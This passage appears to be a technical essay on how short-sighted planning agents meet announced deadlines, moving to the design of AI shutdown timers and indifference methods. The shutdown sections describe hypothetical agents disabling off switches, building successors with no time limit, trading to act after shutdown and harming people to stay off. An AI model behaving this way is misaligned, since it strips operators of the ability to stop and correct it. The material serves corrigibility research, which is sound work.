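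For the first five steps, the controller finds a plan that keeps the object inside the boundary for the length of its window. At the next step, no such plan exists, and the program stops with an error. By following the earlier plans, the controller had moved the object to a position where it could no longer stop before crossing the boundary.

A common way to guarantee recursive feasibility is to require each plan to end in a *control-invariant set*, a group of permitted states in which the controller can keep the system forever. At the next step, the controller can follow the rest of its old plan and add one action that keeps the system in the set, so it always has at least one permitted plan, although it may find a better one. When Fink adds this requirement, the controller brakes as hard as it can from the start and stops the object in time.

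This guarantee applies only to the limits the engineer used to calculate the set. Under the old rules, the agent could hold 20 contracts forever, so a plan that ended with 20 open contracts was safe. After the announcement, that plan is safe only if enough time remains to close them. The controller may run as before, but the proof that it will always find a permitted plan no longer holds.

Suppose an engineer builds the new rule into a controller with k = 5 as an absolute limit of zero open contracts from day 60. The controller will find a permitted plan every day until day 54 and none on day 55, so the absence of errors until then is no evidence that it will comply. Fink's program stops when it finds no permitted plan, whereas the planner in the European energy model continues because it can exceed its carbon budget for a penalty. Anyone who sets a date for such a system needs to know which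 of these it will do, since a controller that stops on day 55 would leave all 20 contracts open.

Recursive feasibility is harder to guarantee without restricting where plans end. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, review the alternatives. One is to ensure that the controller can stay within the limits from every permitted state, which they describe as very hard. Another is to use a long enough window, but the lengths proven to work are typically very large.

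Perez and colleagues instead divide the window into N ordinary steps and a tail whose costs they multiply by a weight λ. They define a region around the target in which the controller is known to work and the unweighted cost of the tail is at most β. Every step outside this region costs at least d, so if the best plan is still outside it after N steps, that plan costs more than Nd + λβ. If the best plan costs no more than this, the controller will reach the region and keep finding permitted plans afterwards.

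Increasing the weight λ enlarges the set of starting states for which this guarantee holds. A large enough λ extends the guarantee to any state from which the controller can reach the region within N steps, but no λ extends it to a state from which the controller needs more than N steps.

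## Designing rules that a short-sighted agent meets on time

The agent with 20 contracts and k = 5 was late because it could close only five contracts between the day it first saw the cost and day 60. Someone with access to its program could lengthen its planning window, retrain its terminal value function (V), or restrict the plans it may choose. A regulator usually has no such access, but can set interim requirements or charge for commitments that will slow compliance. Such a charge only keeps the amount of work from growing. Each of the other four remedies can make the agent start on day 40, as an agent with full foresight would.

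### Lengthening the window

A window of k = 20 is long enough for the agent to comply if its V is not stale. The extra computation depends on how the agent searches. The agent decides each day whether to close a contract, so a planner that tries every sequence compares 64 plans with k = 5 and about 2.1 million with k = 20. A planner that tracks only the day and the number of open contracts considers 231 combinations. Prat and colleagues mention that another team groups distant periods together to reduce computation. Six single days followed by three five-day blocks cover the same 21 days with nine decisions.

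A longer window also makes the agent rely more on its model of the world. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so errors build up. If each step increases the existing error by 10% and adds a new error equal to the first, the total is about 6 times the single-step error after 5 steps and 57 times after 20. The planner also searches for the highest-scoring plans, and some score well only because the model is wrong about them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as a failure of decision-making as well as of prediction.

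For this reason a shorter horizon can be better even when computation is free. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study an agent that estimates its model from n observations of each action in each state. They measure the horizon by the discount factor γ that the agent plans with, which may be lower than the factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ that determines how well it really does. With probability at least 1−δ, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most

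$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could look best to an agent planning with γ. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which disappears as γ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model. It shrinks with more data and grows with γ, partly because a longer horizon gives the agent more policies it could mistake for the best one. At γ = 0, only one policy can look best, barring ties, because the agent takes the highest immediate reward.

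Jiang and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. On 1,000 random problems with ten states each, the best planning horizon was shorter than the true one and lengthened with the amount of data. They also tested a search program that had an accurate model but could simulate only a limited number of continuations. The best search depth was intermediate with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations, and it increased with the number of simulations.

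Newer planners with learned models give mixed results with longer horizons. *HaM-World* (2026) reports the best results on four simulated control tasks with horizons of 6 to 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's usual six, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. *VIGOR* (2026) reached similar final performance with horizons of 3, 5 and 10 on two tasks, but learned more slowly with the longer ones. The HaM-World test changed the horizon of an already trained system, whereas VIGOR learned with each horizon from the start, which may explain part of the difference.

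A short horizon can also work better when an agent has poor information. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, trained agents to balance a pole on a cart. The longest horizon was best when the agents had accurate sensors. A shorter horizon could do better when the sensors were moderately noisy, but no horizon worked when they were very noisy.

None of these experiments involved an announced date, which the agent knows exactly even if its other forecasts are poor. It could therefore search the next few days in detail and check only one simple plan, such as closing a contract every day, all the way to day 60. Some lookahead of this kind seems particularly useful for language-model agents. In tests with no randomness, *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents choosing one step at a time made short-sighted mistakes early and rarely recovered.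 Agents that compared whole sequences of future steps stayed on a correct path for longer and recovered more often.

A longer window does not remove a stale V. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses long simulations so that discounting reduces the weight of the final V, but the reduction may be small. Going from k = 5 to k = 20 lowers the weight from 0.74 to 0.34 at γ = 0.95, but only from 0.94 to 0.81 at γ = 0.99. The agent with 20 contracts does not discount, so V keeps its full weight. With k = 20 and a stale value of 250 per contract, it starts on day 42 and has two contracts open on day 60. With a stale value of 600, it starts on day 46 and has six open.

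### Telling the value function how much time is left

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple example to show why a value function needs the time remaining as an input. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. After jumping, it loses 1 at every step until the episode ends. Jumping at the last moment is best, but an agent that can't tell when that is should never jump. An agent given the number of steps remaining can learn to wait until the last moment to jump.

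Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2021), in *Bellman's Principle of Optimality in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Time-Varying Tasks*, tested a rule change at a known time. Their agent, which also balanced a pole on a cart, earned 1.5 per step for keeping the cart on the left during the first 100 steps, then 4 per step for keeping it on the right during the next 50. An agent whose value function included the time crossed to the right at step 93 on average, giving up a few small rewards to be in place for the larger ones. It earned 336 out of a possible 350. An agent whose value function did not include the time went to the right almost immediately and earned 240.

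In the contract example, V would need two inputs, the number of open contracts and the number of days left. Once V has learned that having more contracts than days leads to a violation, an agent with k = 5 starts on day 40, even though the first payment is still 15 days outside its window. But the difference V has to learn is fairly small. Starting one day late earns an extra 20 and loses 100, so an error of more than 80 in comparing the two outcomes would delay the start. A neural network that smooths over the boundary between 14 contracts and 15 could easily make such an error.

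If the rule's start date can change, the number of days left is a better input for V than the day number. Pardo and colleagues point out that the time elapsed is enough only if the time limit never varies. If V takes the day number and has learned from simulations in which the rule always began on day 65, the agent will start on day 45 and have five contracts open on day 60, even if that date changes. If V takes the number of days left, the agent can use the new date as soon as someone announces it. The simulations should still include many dates, some of them too close to meet, because an agent that always had 65 days' notice may never have had 20 contracts open with ten days left.

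Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's main experiment used one fixed date for the change, so it does not show that their agent would respond to a different date. In a second experiment, the change came at a random time between steps 150 and 160. The agent started moving the cart at about step 152 and lost only about 1% of the possible reward, so training can also prepare an agent for an uncertain date.

The clock slows learning because the agent must learn a value for every combination of situation and time. With 21 possible numbers of open contracts on each of 60 days, the contract agent would have 1,260 combinations. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa make learning easier by splitting the period into stages and training a separate agent for each, starting with the last. The estimated value at the start of one stage becomes the final reward of the stage before it, so the earlier agent learns to prepare for the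 later rule.

Training episodes should not simply end on the effective date, because that can produce a fixed-end agent. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent to control a simulated one-legged robot in 300-step episodes, with the remaining time included in its input. It learned to throw the robot forward just before the end, which gained some distance but would have made the robot fall if the episode had continued. For tasks that continue after the training episode ends, they add the estimated value of the last state to the episode's rewards. An agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps kept the robot hopping for at least a million steps.

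### Limiting where a plan may end

A designer with access to the planner can instead forbid any plan that would leave the agent unable to comply. In the contract example, the number of open contracts at the end of the window must not exceed the number of days left before day 60. A plan made on day 39 with k = 5 runs to the start of day 45, when 15 days are left. The agent has to close five contracts in those six days, so it can wait that day. A plan made on day 40 runs to the start of day 46, when 14 days are left. The agent has to close six contracts in six days, so it starts on day 40.

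The agent can then always find a permitted plan, because adding one more closure to the rest of yesterday's plan keeps it within the limit. *SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses the same kind of argument for a quadrotor, with a set of permitted end states that changes over time. The window's length does not affect compliance here, so even an agent with k = 0 would start on day 40. V does not affect it either, because the agent cannot choose a plan that the limit forbids, however highly it values an open contract.

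The limit can be hard to work out. For the contracts it takes one subtraction, but *Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) notes that finding a suitable set of end states is difficult for general non-linear systems. The limit may also leave something out. The designer here assumed that the agent could close any contract in a day, but suppose that on day 30 someone offers it one that it can't close for 40 days. Signing would give the agent 21 contracts, within the 24 that the limit allows at the end of its window, so the agent may sign. The contract will then cost 1,000 from day 60 to day 69. More generally, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that fixed limits can become unsafe or too cautious as conditions change.

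The limit must be stricter when progress is uncertain. *Network Epidemic Control via Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that its controller will keep finding permitted plans if its forecasts are exact, and extends the proof to bounded forecast errors by planning for the worst of them. Suppose that up to five attempts to close a contract could fail. The agent is safe if its open contracts never exceed the days left minus the number of failures still possible. This limit makes it start on day 35. A failed attempt reduces both the days left and the possible failures by one, so the limit stays the same and the agent still has a permitted plan.

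If the number of failures has no bound, no limit can guarantee success. The designer could then require a high probability of compliance. Limiting the average violation would be riskier, because an average of at most two open contracts on day 60 would allow the agent to leave 15 open in one case in ten. The program also needs a fallback for days when it finds no permitted plan, such as closing a contract anyway. Otherwise it might stop after its first failure with almost all its contracts open.

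A similar limit can work outside the planner. Engineers use *control barrier functions* to measure how far a system is from the edge of the safe region, and block any action that would take it over the edge. For the contracts, the function would be the number of days left minus the number of open contracts. It starts at 40, falls by one on each day of waiting and stays the same when the agent closes a contract. If the agent keeps waiting, the function reaches zero on day 40, and a filter that checks every action would no longer let the agent wait. *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* (Dimarogonas, 2025) gives a method for constructing such functions when the limits change over time. To use it, the designer must know at least part of a set in which the system can stay safe indefinitely.

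These designs rely on a known date. *Variable-Horizon Model Predictive Control for Switched Systems* (Zhao, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) covers systems whose behaviour and limits change abruptly at unknown times. Its controller brings the system into a set of states from which it can satisfy whichever limits come next, and lengthens its window after each change. The method needs a minimum time between changes. An agent that might receive a ban on contracts at any time, with 12 days' notice, could do something similar by never holding more than 12 contracts. It would earn 8 a day less for as long as no ban came.

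### Milestones that fit inside the window

A regulator who can't change the planner can divide the rule into milestones. Suppose the agent may have at most 15 contracts open from day 45, 10 from day 50, 5 from day 55 and none from day 60, and pays 100 a day for each contract above the current limit. With k = 5 and no stale value, it sees the first milestone on day 40 and closes five contracts in time. It sees the next milestone on day 45, so it keeps closing contracts and closes the last one on day 59.

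With k = 4, the agent sees the first milestone on day 41 and misses it by one contract. It closes that contract a day late, misses each later milestone by one as well, and has one contract open on day 60. The shortfall stays at one only because each limit remains in force until the next one replaces it. If the regulator checked only on the four dates, the agent would have no reason to catch up between them, and would have 16, 12, 8 and 4 contracts open on those dates.

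The work that each milestone adds therefore has to fit inside the window. The table shows how many contracts remain open on day 60 at different milestone spacings, with the same penalty of 100 a day.

| Milestones | k = 5 | k = 4 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60 only | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| Every 10 days, 10 contracts each | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Every 5 days, 5 contracts each | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Every 2 days, 2 contracts each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

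Even milestones that are too far apart greatly reduce violations. With k = 4, a rule that applies only from day 60 leads to 136 contract-days of violation, and milestones every five days reduce this to one. Closer milestones require more inspections and give the agent less freedom over when to do the work.

Milestones also partly work on a fixed-end agent, whereas a longer window would not. Managers who count profits only up to day 50 would meet the milestones on days 45 and 50, then stop with 10 contracts still open. To get those closed too, the regulator would have to set the last milestone no later than day 50.

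The interim amounts have to be achievable. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) uses the time remaining to convert a total safety budget into limits on individual states. Dividing a budget equally can fail. In the European energy model described earlier, an equal annual share of the carbon budget would have been about a fifth of Europe's recent annual emissions, and no industry with a limited building speed could have met that at the start. The early milestones would have to require construction, and the large emissions cuts would come later.

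### Charging now for slower compliance later

A charge can deter commitments that would lengthen the lead time, such as the ten extra contracts in the earlier example. With k = 5 and no stale value, a new contract is worth at most 6 to the agent, 1 for each day in its window. A signing fee of 10 would therefore prevent the extra contracts. The fee would not make the agent close its existing contracts sooner, so 15 would still be open on day 60.

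If V still gives each contract a value of 250, the fee has to be more than 256. A fee based on the future cost is safer than one based on a guess about V. For the 40-day contract in the earlier example, the regulator would charge the full 3,000 when the agent signs, and the contract would not look worthwhile even with a stale value of 600.

A far-sighted agent would pay twice under this scheme, once on signing and again from day 60. The regulator can avoid this by treating the 3,000 as a deposit and deducting the later charges from it. A far-sighted agent that does not discount then pays the same total as before, while the short-sighted agent sees only a payment of 3,000 today. Any such charge requires the regulator to know which commitments will cause delay. For example, a fee on new contracts does not deter an agent from dismissing the staff who know how to close them.

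### What a stale value does to each remedy

The table gives the number of contracts open on day 60 for different stale values per contract. The planning horizon is k = 5 except in the second row.

| Remedy | Stale value 0 | Stale value 250 | Stale value 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Window of k = 20 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Limit on the window's end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five-day milestones, penalty of 100 a day | 0 | 2 | 20 |
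| Five-day milestones, penalty of 700 a day | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table omits retraining V with the number of days left as an input, because retraining replaces the stale value. If the retraining works, no contracts are open on day 60.

With a penalty of 100 and a stale value of 250, the agent waits until three days of penalties are inside its window, so it starts on day 42 and stays two days behind. With a stale value of 600, it ignores the milestones as it ignored the original rule, pays the interim penalties, and still has all 20 contracts on day 60.

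The agent will start on day 40 only if the penalty for a single day exceeds the stale value plus up to six days of earnings. The higher penalty must also apply on the final date. If the regulator charged 700 a day for missing the interim milestones but left the charge for missing the final date at 100, an agent with a stale value of 600 would close 15 contracts on time and keep the last five.

### Choosing a design when the horizon is uncertain

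A regulator rarely knows k precisely, and k may vary. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that chooses its planning horizon for each state according to how accurate its model is there. Such an agent might look 20 steps ahead in familiar conditions but only three after an announcement puts it in unfamiliar ones.

If the designer can change the planner or filter the agent's actions, the best choice is a limit on the end state, provided the designer can calculate it, because it works for every k. The designer has to install it in time, because an agent with 20 contracts on day 45 has no permitted plan left. If nobody can calculate the limit but a good simulator exists, the next option is to retrain V with the time remaining. A longer window is worth adding if the model is accurate, but relying on it alone would be risky when V is stale.

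If nobody can modify the agent, the regulator should fit the milestones to the shortest plausible horizon. An early milestone can also show how far ahead the agent acts. Suppose the regulator allows at most 15 open contracts from day 30, with a penalty of 100 a day, and finds 17 open on that day. The agent started three days ahead, either because k = 3 or because k = 5 and it has a stale value of 250. The regulator does not need to know which, since a limit of 12 contracts on day 48, lowered by three every three days, will bring the agent into full compliance by day 60 in both cases. For an agent that would have met the early milestone, closing five contracts 15 days early costs 75 in lost earnings, which is little compared with the 12,000 that the agent with k = 5 paid for starting late.

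### What enforcement on the date can replace

The agent does not need to look ahead if someone else can carry out the rule when it takes effect. If a law voids all the contracts on day 60, the agent has none that day, whatever it had planned. Similarly, an operator who can cut a machine's power does not need a shutdown timer that rewards the machine for switching itself off by a set time.

This works only if the enforcer can act faster than the agent. An inspector who takes over on day 60 and, like the agent, can close only one contract a day would need 15 days, and the violation would still total 120 contract-days. At three contracts a day, it would total 45.

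Enforcing a rule on its start date also can't make up for preparation the agent skipped. A government can seal an old furnace on the day of a ban, but the factory will have no heat until it builds a new one, and it will still owe money on a ten-year fuel contract. Customers whose contracts become void overnight have no time to find another supplier. If the notice period was meant to prevent such losses, someone has to check the agent's progress before the date, using milestones or a filter on its actions.

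## Setting a shutdown date

If an operator can't cut an agent's power on the chosen date, the agent has to switch itself off, and its objective may give it a reason not to. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the problem: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that has to fetch coffee will fail if someone turns it off first, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even though nobody gave it the goal of staying on.

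Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument needs further assumptions. An agent may have several goals, and one of them, such as respect for people's wishes, could outweigh its reasons for staying on. A designer can also change those reasons directly, for example with a *shutdown timer*, which makes the agent's rewards depend on the clock. The agent would then lose more reward by staying on after a set date than it could ever gain.

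### A penalty for still running

The designer chooses a date, τ. From step 0 to step τ−1, the agent earns ordinary rewards for its task, each between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. At step τ, it receives nothing if it is off. If it is still running, it pays a penalty of

$$P=\tau\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,C$$

where C is a number greater than 1. The objective ends there. The largest difference that the agent's choices could make to its total task reward is $\tau(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$, so the penalty is C times as large as anything it could gain by staying on.

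Suppose τ = 100, rewards range from 0 to 1 and C = 10, which makes the penalty 1,000. An agent that is certain to be off at step 100 earns at least 0. An agent with a 15% chance of still running then earns at most 100 − 0.15 × 1,000 = −50 on average, so its policy cannot be optimal.

The general proof makes the same comparison. Let p be the probability that an optimal agent is off at step τ. The agent earns at most $\tau r_{\max}-(1-p)P$. If there is some policy that shuts down with certainty, that policy earns at least $\tau r_{\min}$, and the optimal agent must do at least as well. Therefore

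$$\tau r_{\max}-(1-p)P\ \ge\ \tau r_{\min}\quad\Rightarrow\quad 1-p\ \le\ \frac{\tau(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{P}=\frac{1}{C}$$

An optimal agent thus shuts down with probability at least 1 − 1/C. For C = 10, this bound is 90%. For C = 100, the bound is 99% and the penalty is 10,000.

These figures are pessimistic because the proof compares the best possible result of staying on with the worst possible result of shutting down. If the agent can get a reward of 1 at every step and needs only the last step to shut down, shutting down lowers its total reward by at most 1. Even with C = 10, its chance of still running can't exceed 1 in 1,000.

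The proof assumes that some policy achieves shutdown with certainty. If the most reliable policy achieves it only with probability q, the same calculation gives a minimum shutdown probability of q − 1/C, which stays below q however large the penalty C is. With q = 99%, the guarantee falls from 90% to 89% for C = 10 and from 99% to 98% for C = 100.

The designer also has to define "off". Conitzer points out that an agent whose goal is to press a shutdown button might find a way to press it and stay on, while an agent whose goal is just to be off might choose a destructive way to shut down. He suggests making the goal to shut down by pressing the button.

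The reward for being off before the date matters too, because working has to earn more than being off while the task lasts. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that receives negative rewards everywhere except in the shutdown state, where it receives zero. It shuts down as soon as it can, which is fairly safe but not very useful. The same would happen under a timer if the task rewards ranged from −1 to 0 and being off earned 0. The agent would have no reason to start work, even though the penalty would still be 1,000.

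An agent with a shutdown timer is a fixed-end agent, so it will not abandon its plan to shut down just because the date is closer. It also has no reason to tamper with its clock, because a wrong clock could make it miss the date and pay the penalty. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* similarly treats a deadline mainly as a property of the agent's utility function rather than part of the environment.

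### How a short-sighted agent responds to the timer

The guarantee is for an optimal agent, but a slightly weaker one holds for an agent that makes small mistakes. If the agent's expected total is within ε of the best possible, its chance of still running is at most 1/C + ε/P. With ε = 50, this is 15% for C = 10 and 1.5% for C = 100. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, for a different design, the probability of a safety violation also stays bounded if planning and learning are only slightly inaccurate.

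A sliding-window agent can be much further from optimal, but with k = 5 it does as well as an agent with unlimited foresight if shutting down takes one step. The penalty at step 100 enters its window at step 95, so it works until step 98 and shuts down at step 99. Even k = 1 would be enough, but an agent with k = 0 would not consider the penalty until it was due.

Now suppose that shutting down takes ten steps, during which the agent earns nothing. It may have to save its work, hand over its tasks and bring machinery to a safe stop. It would have to begin at step 90 to avoid the penalty. By step 95 it is too late, so the agent has no reason to begin. It works until step 99 for a total of 100 and then incurs the penalty of 1,000. An agent with unlimited foresight would have earned 90. The short-sighted agent falls 990 short of that, and the formula above gives no guarantee for an error that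 large.

Charging the penalty again at every later step does not help when k = 9. Whenever the agent considers shutting down, the first penalty it could avoid is ten steps away, outside its window. Unless its terminal value function (V) gives some credit for a partly completed shutdown, it will keep working and incurring the penalty for ever. With k = 10, it would shut down on time. The agent with twenty contracts eventually complied because each contract it closed saved money by itself, whereas a shutdown saves nothing until it is complete.

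Milestones can solve this problem. Suppose the agent must have completed one stage of the shutdown by step 91, two by step 92 and so on, and is penalized at every step for each overdue stage. Then k = 1 is enough to make it begin at step 90. A value function that takes the remaining time as an input could also make it begin then.

Rewarding the agent for each stage it reaches would be riskier. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study an agent that must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a large reward, after which it usually waits a long time before it can try again. If the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of the final reward, the agent can collect more reward by staying there forever, which is the worst possible result under the true rewards. Similarly, an agent rewarded for every step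 it spent in the ninth stage of a shutdown might never finish the tenth. A penalty for being behind schedule avoids this because the agent never gains reward by lingering.

A stale V can make the timer fail even when shutdown takes only one step. The penalty of 1,000 outweighs 100 steps of work, but an agent trained on much longer tasks might value its continued operation at 2,000 and accept the penalty to stay on. The designer should set V to zero for every state after the objective ends.

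### Doubts about the clock and the off switch

An agent may not be certain that it has shut down, or that it will stay off until the penalty falls due. This gives it a reason to add safeguards, perhaps by building a second machine to switch it off if the first attempt fails. The article *task goal* illustrates the problem with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "sorcerer's apprentice", whose task is to fill a cauldron before 1pm. Even when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick can't be certain, because its cameras or memory may be faulty. Another bucket slightly increases the probability that the cauldron is full, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop. The deadline does not limit how much effort the broomstick puts into filling the cauldron before 1pm.

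The agent has a reason to leave the timer alone because adding safeguards takes steps away from its work. With a penalty C of 1,000, raising the probability of shutdown from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth 0.9, slightly less than one step of the best work. With a penalty of 10,000 it is worth 9, so the agent would give up as many as nine steps for it. A larger C makes the agent more likely to shut down, but also willing to give up more work to make shutdown more certain. The designer should not choose a C whose guarantee exceeds the reliability of the off switch.

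This defence is weaker if the agent finishes its task early, because it then has no work to sacrifice and even a tiny increase in the probability of shutdown is worth having. *Task goal* suggests a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any plan that meets a set standard, such as a 95% chance that the cauldron is at least 90% full. A satisficer has no reason to keep improving its chances, but it might still meet the standard by flooding the workshop. The designer would therefore need another rule, such as choosing the acceptable plan that uses the least energy.

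Doubt about the time is less serious, because the penalty makes a doubtful agent shut down early. Suppose its clock reads 98, but there is a 5% chance that the true step is already 99. Waiting one more step would earn at most 1 and carry an expected penalty of 50, so the agent shuts down now. An agent that stopped caring at step 100, with no penalty, might instead keep working after its clock passed that step, because only the possibility that the clock was fast would matter to it. The designer can also make the time harder to fake by having the agent accept only digitally signed timestamps from an outside source.

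### Effects that last after the agent is off

The timer penalizes the agent for running after the date, but not for leaving another program running. An agent could create a successor that has no time limit to help with its task, then shut down on schedule while the successor kept running.

Unlike an agent with lasting goals, an agent with a timer gains nothing from what a successor it builds does after step τ. In a discussion of a rival proposal, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, a critic imagines a paperclip maker that secretly builds a successor without a shutdown button to keep making paperclips. An agent with a timer has no such motive, but it also has no reason to give its helpers a time limit. *Human Control* (2023) closes this gap in its definition of shutdown, which counts a system as shut down only if all its subagents have shut down too. A timer that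 used this definition would penalize the agent for a surviving successor if someone could detect it.

Trade can give a finite-horizon agent a reason to influence what happens after it shuts down. Suppose a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry, and a longer-lived agent offers to help in exchange for resources next year. The robot could build a successor to acquire and deliver those resources after it has shut down, so its time limit doesn't prevent the trade. Giving every agent in the environment a time limit wouldn't be enough either, because a chain of short-lived agents could trade with one another and together pursue something far in the future. Such trades are limited by the helper's need to trust the robot's promise, but a robot could earn that trust by making the arrangement impossible to cancel.

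Imitation can have a similar effect. If the task is to act as a person would, the agent earns its reward today by copying someone who saves money, gains influence and prepares for next year. The timer adds no new reasons to affect the distant future, but it does not remove those already in the task.

A shutdown date may also remove good reasons to care about the future. An agent with a one-day objective has no reason to avoid a building design that will collapse next week, unless the designer's reward function penalises it today. A shorter limit gives the agent less time to do harm, but more of the harm it does can fall after the limit, where its objective doesn't count it. A very capable agent could do a lot of damage in a day, so the safe length of the limit depends on how capable the agent is.

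### What training may produce

A designer can specify the timer exactly and still get an agent with a different goal. Training rewards behaviour, and an agent that only wants to complete tasks might shut down on time in every training run because the tasks were always finished by then. It might carry on past the limit if given a longer task. Conitzer raises the same concern about his own proposal, in which an AI's main goal is to get itself shut down. The trained system may appear to have the right goal but fail to pursue it outside the situations people tested.

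The best reply is to calculate the optimal policy, working backwards from the penalty at step τ, instead of training an approximation. This works when the agent has few possible states and actions, as in the contract example, but is rarely feasible for an agent that sees camera images or writes text. For those agents, the proof describes the behaviour that is optimal under the rewards, and only testing can show whether training has produced it.

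An agent with a short reward period may still learn to reason beyond it. For example, a language model trained only to predict the next word might learn to plan further ahead, because thinking about the rest of the sentence could help it make that prediction.

### The operator's role

Thorstad reports that the philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the *shutdown problem* as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The timer does not solve this problem, because the operator can't use it to stop the agent early once the agent is running, and the agent may resist attempts to stop it early.

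Still, a time limit weakens the incentive to resist. Suppose the laundry robot could spend two minutes making itself impossible to switch off. This would use a fifth of its ten minutes, so it is worthwhile only if the robot thinks there is more than a 20% chance that someone would otherwise switch it off before it folded anything. For a robot with 10,000 minutes of work ahead, the threshold would be 0.02%. The laundry robot also gains nothing from a plan that would take a day to give it more power.

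A timer therefore complements an off switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the off switch with a method for changing an agent's goal so that it accepts shutdown and does not try to influence whether the operator presses the button. Other proposals make the agent ignore how long it will run.

### Indifference methods

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers the more general problem of getting an agent to change its behaviour without the agent trying to influence or exploit the change. One of its methods switches the agent from a reward function R to another, R′, after step t. A shutdown date is a special case in which R′ rewards being off.

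Their example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to people who wear them. Half of the visitors are adults, and the robot's guess from their appearance is right two times in three. A human checks one visitor in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if the check finds a mistake. It earns 1 for each drink it sells. The robot earns about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone. Giving them to everyone prepares the robot for the second stage of its job, but the designer does not want it to prepare in this case.

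To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke pay the agent a *corrective reward* just after the change:

$$C_{\text{corr}}=V^*(R)-V(R')$$

Here $V^*(R)$ is the total reward the agent could have expected by acting optimally if R had stayed in force, and $V(R')$ is what it now expects from R′. The agent maximises R′ plus the corrective reward. Before the change, the expected reward from R′ cancels out, leaving only $V^*(R)$, so the agent acts as if R would last. After the change, the corrective reward is already fixed, so the agent maximises R′. The concert robot therefore gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, and still sells drinks later.

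This produces different behaviour from a timer. Suppose a machine can earn a reward of 1 per step for 200 steps, but its operator wants it off from step 100. At step 90 it could spend five steps on maintenance that would raise this to 1.5 from step 100.

- With a timer, the machine skips the maintenance, which would cost 5 and bring no benefit before the date.
- With the corrective reward, it compares 245 for the full 200 steps with maintenance and 200 without, so it does the maintenance and then shuts down.

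The corrective reward is useful if someone else will take over the machine, and it also prevents last-minute tricks like the hopping robot's final leap. But an agent that acts as if it will run for ever may seek power accordingly. It also ignores the shutdown date, so it would begin a ten-step shutdown only at step 100.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that the agent has no reason to preserve the corrective reward, because it would not expect to gain or lose anything by deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of R′, which gives the agent a small incentive to keep the corrective reward. An agent with a timer has a much larger incentive to keep its penalty, because its future self might not shut down without it, and that would be a large loss by its present rewards.

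Another of their methods makes an agent act as if an event will never happen, by giving it the same fixed reward whenever the event happens. In principle, this could make the laundry robot ignore the possibility of an early shutdown. However, it works only for events the agent cannot make more or less likely, which they call *unriggable*. A shutdown is unriggable if a lottery outside the robot's control decides it, but not if it depends on how the operator reacts to the robot. The arrival of step τ is also unriggable, so the timer can attach a penalty to it without giving the agent a reason to delay the date.

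### Earning until tomorrow, then shutting down

Instead of setting a timer, an operator could simply tell an agent to earn as much money as possible until tomorrow, and then to maximise the probability that it is off. This changes the agent's objective tomorrow without limiting its planning horizon or giving its objective an end date, so it is not equivalent to a timer.

The second goal could last forever. If being off next year counts as much as being off tomorrow, the agent has a reason to prevent anyone from ever turning it on again, and one way to do that would be to harm the people who might. An agent that takes the second goal into account today could start preparing before tomorrow. An agent with k = 5 would not consider the change until five steps before it happened, whatever dates the instruction gave.

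The operator could fix this by rewarding the agent only for being off at one moment, and adding that reward to the money in a single total. This is essentially the shutdown timer. Using a single total limits how much the agent will give up to make shutdown more certain. With a penalty of 1,000, raising the probability of shutdown from 99.99% to 99.999% is worth only 0.09, so an agent with useful work left would not use a whole step on it, whereas an agent whose only remaining goal is to be off has no other use for its time.

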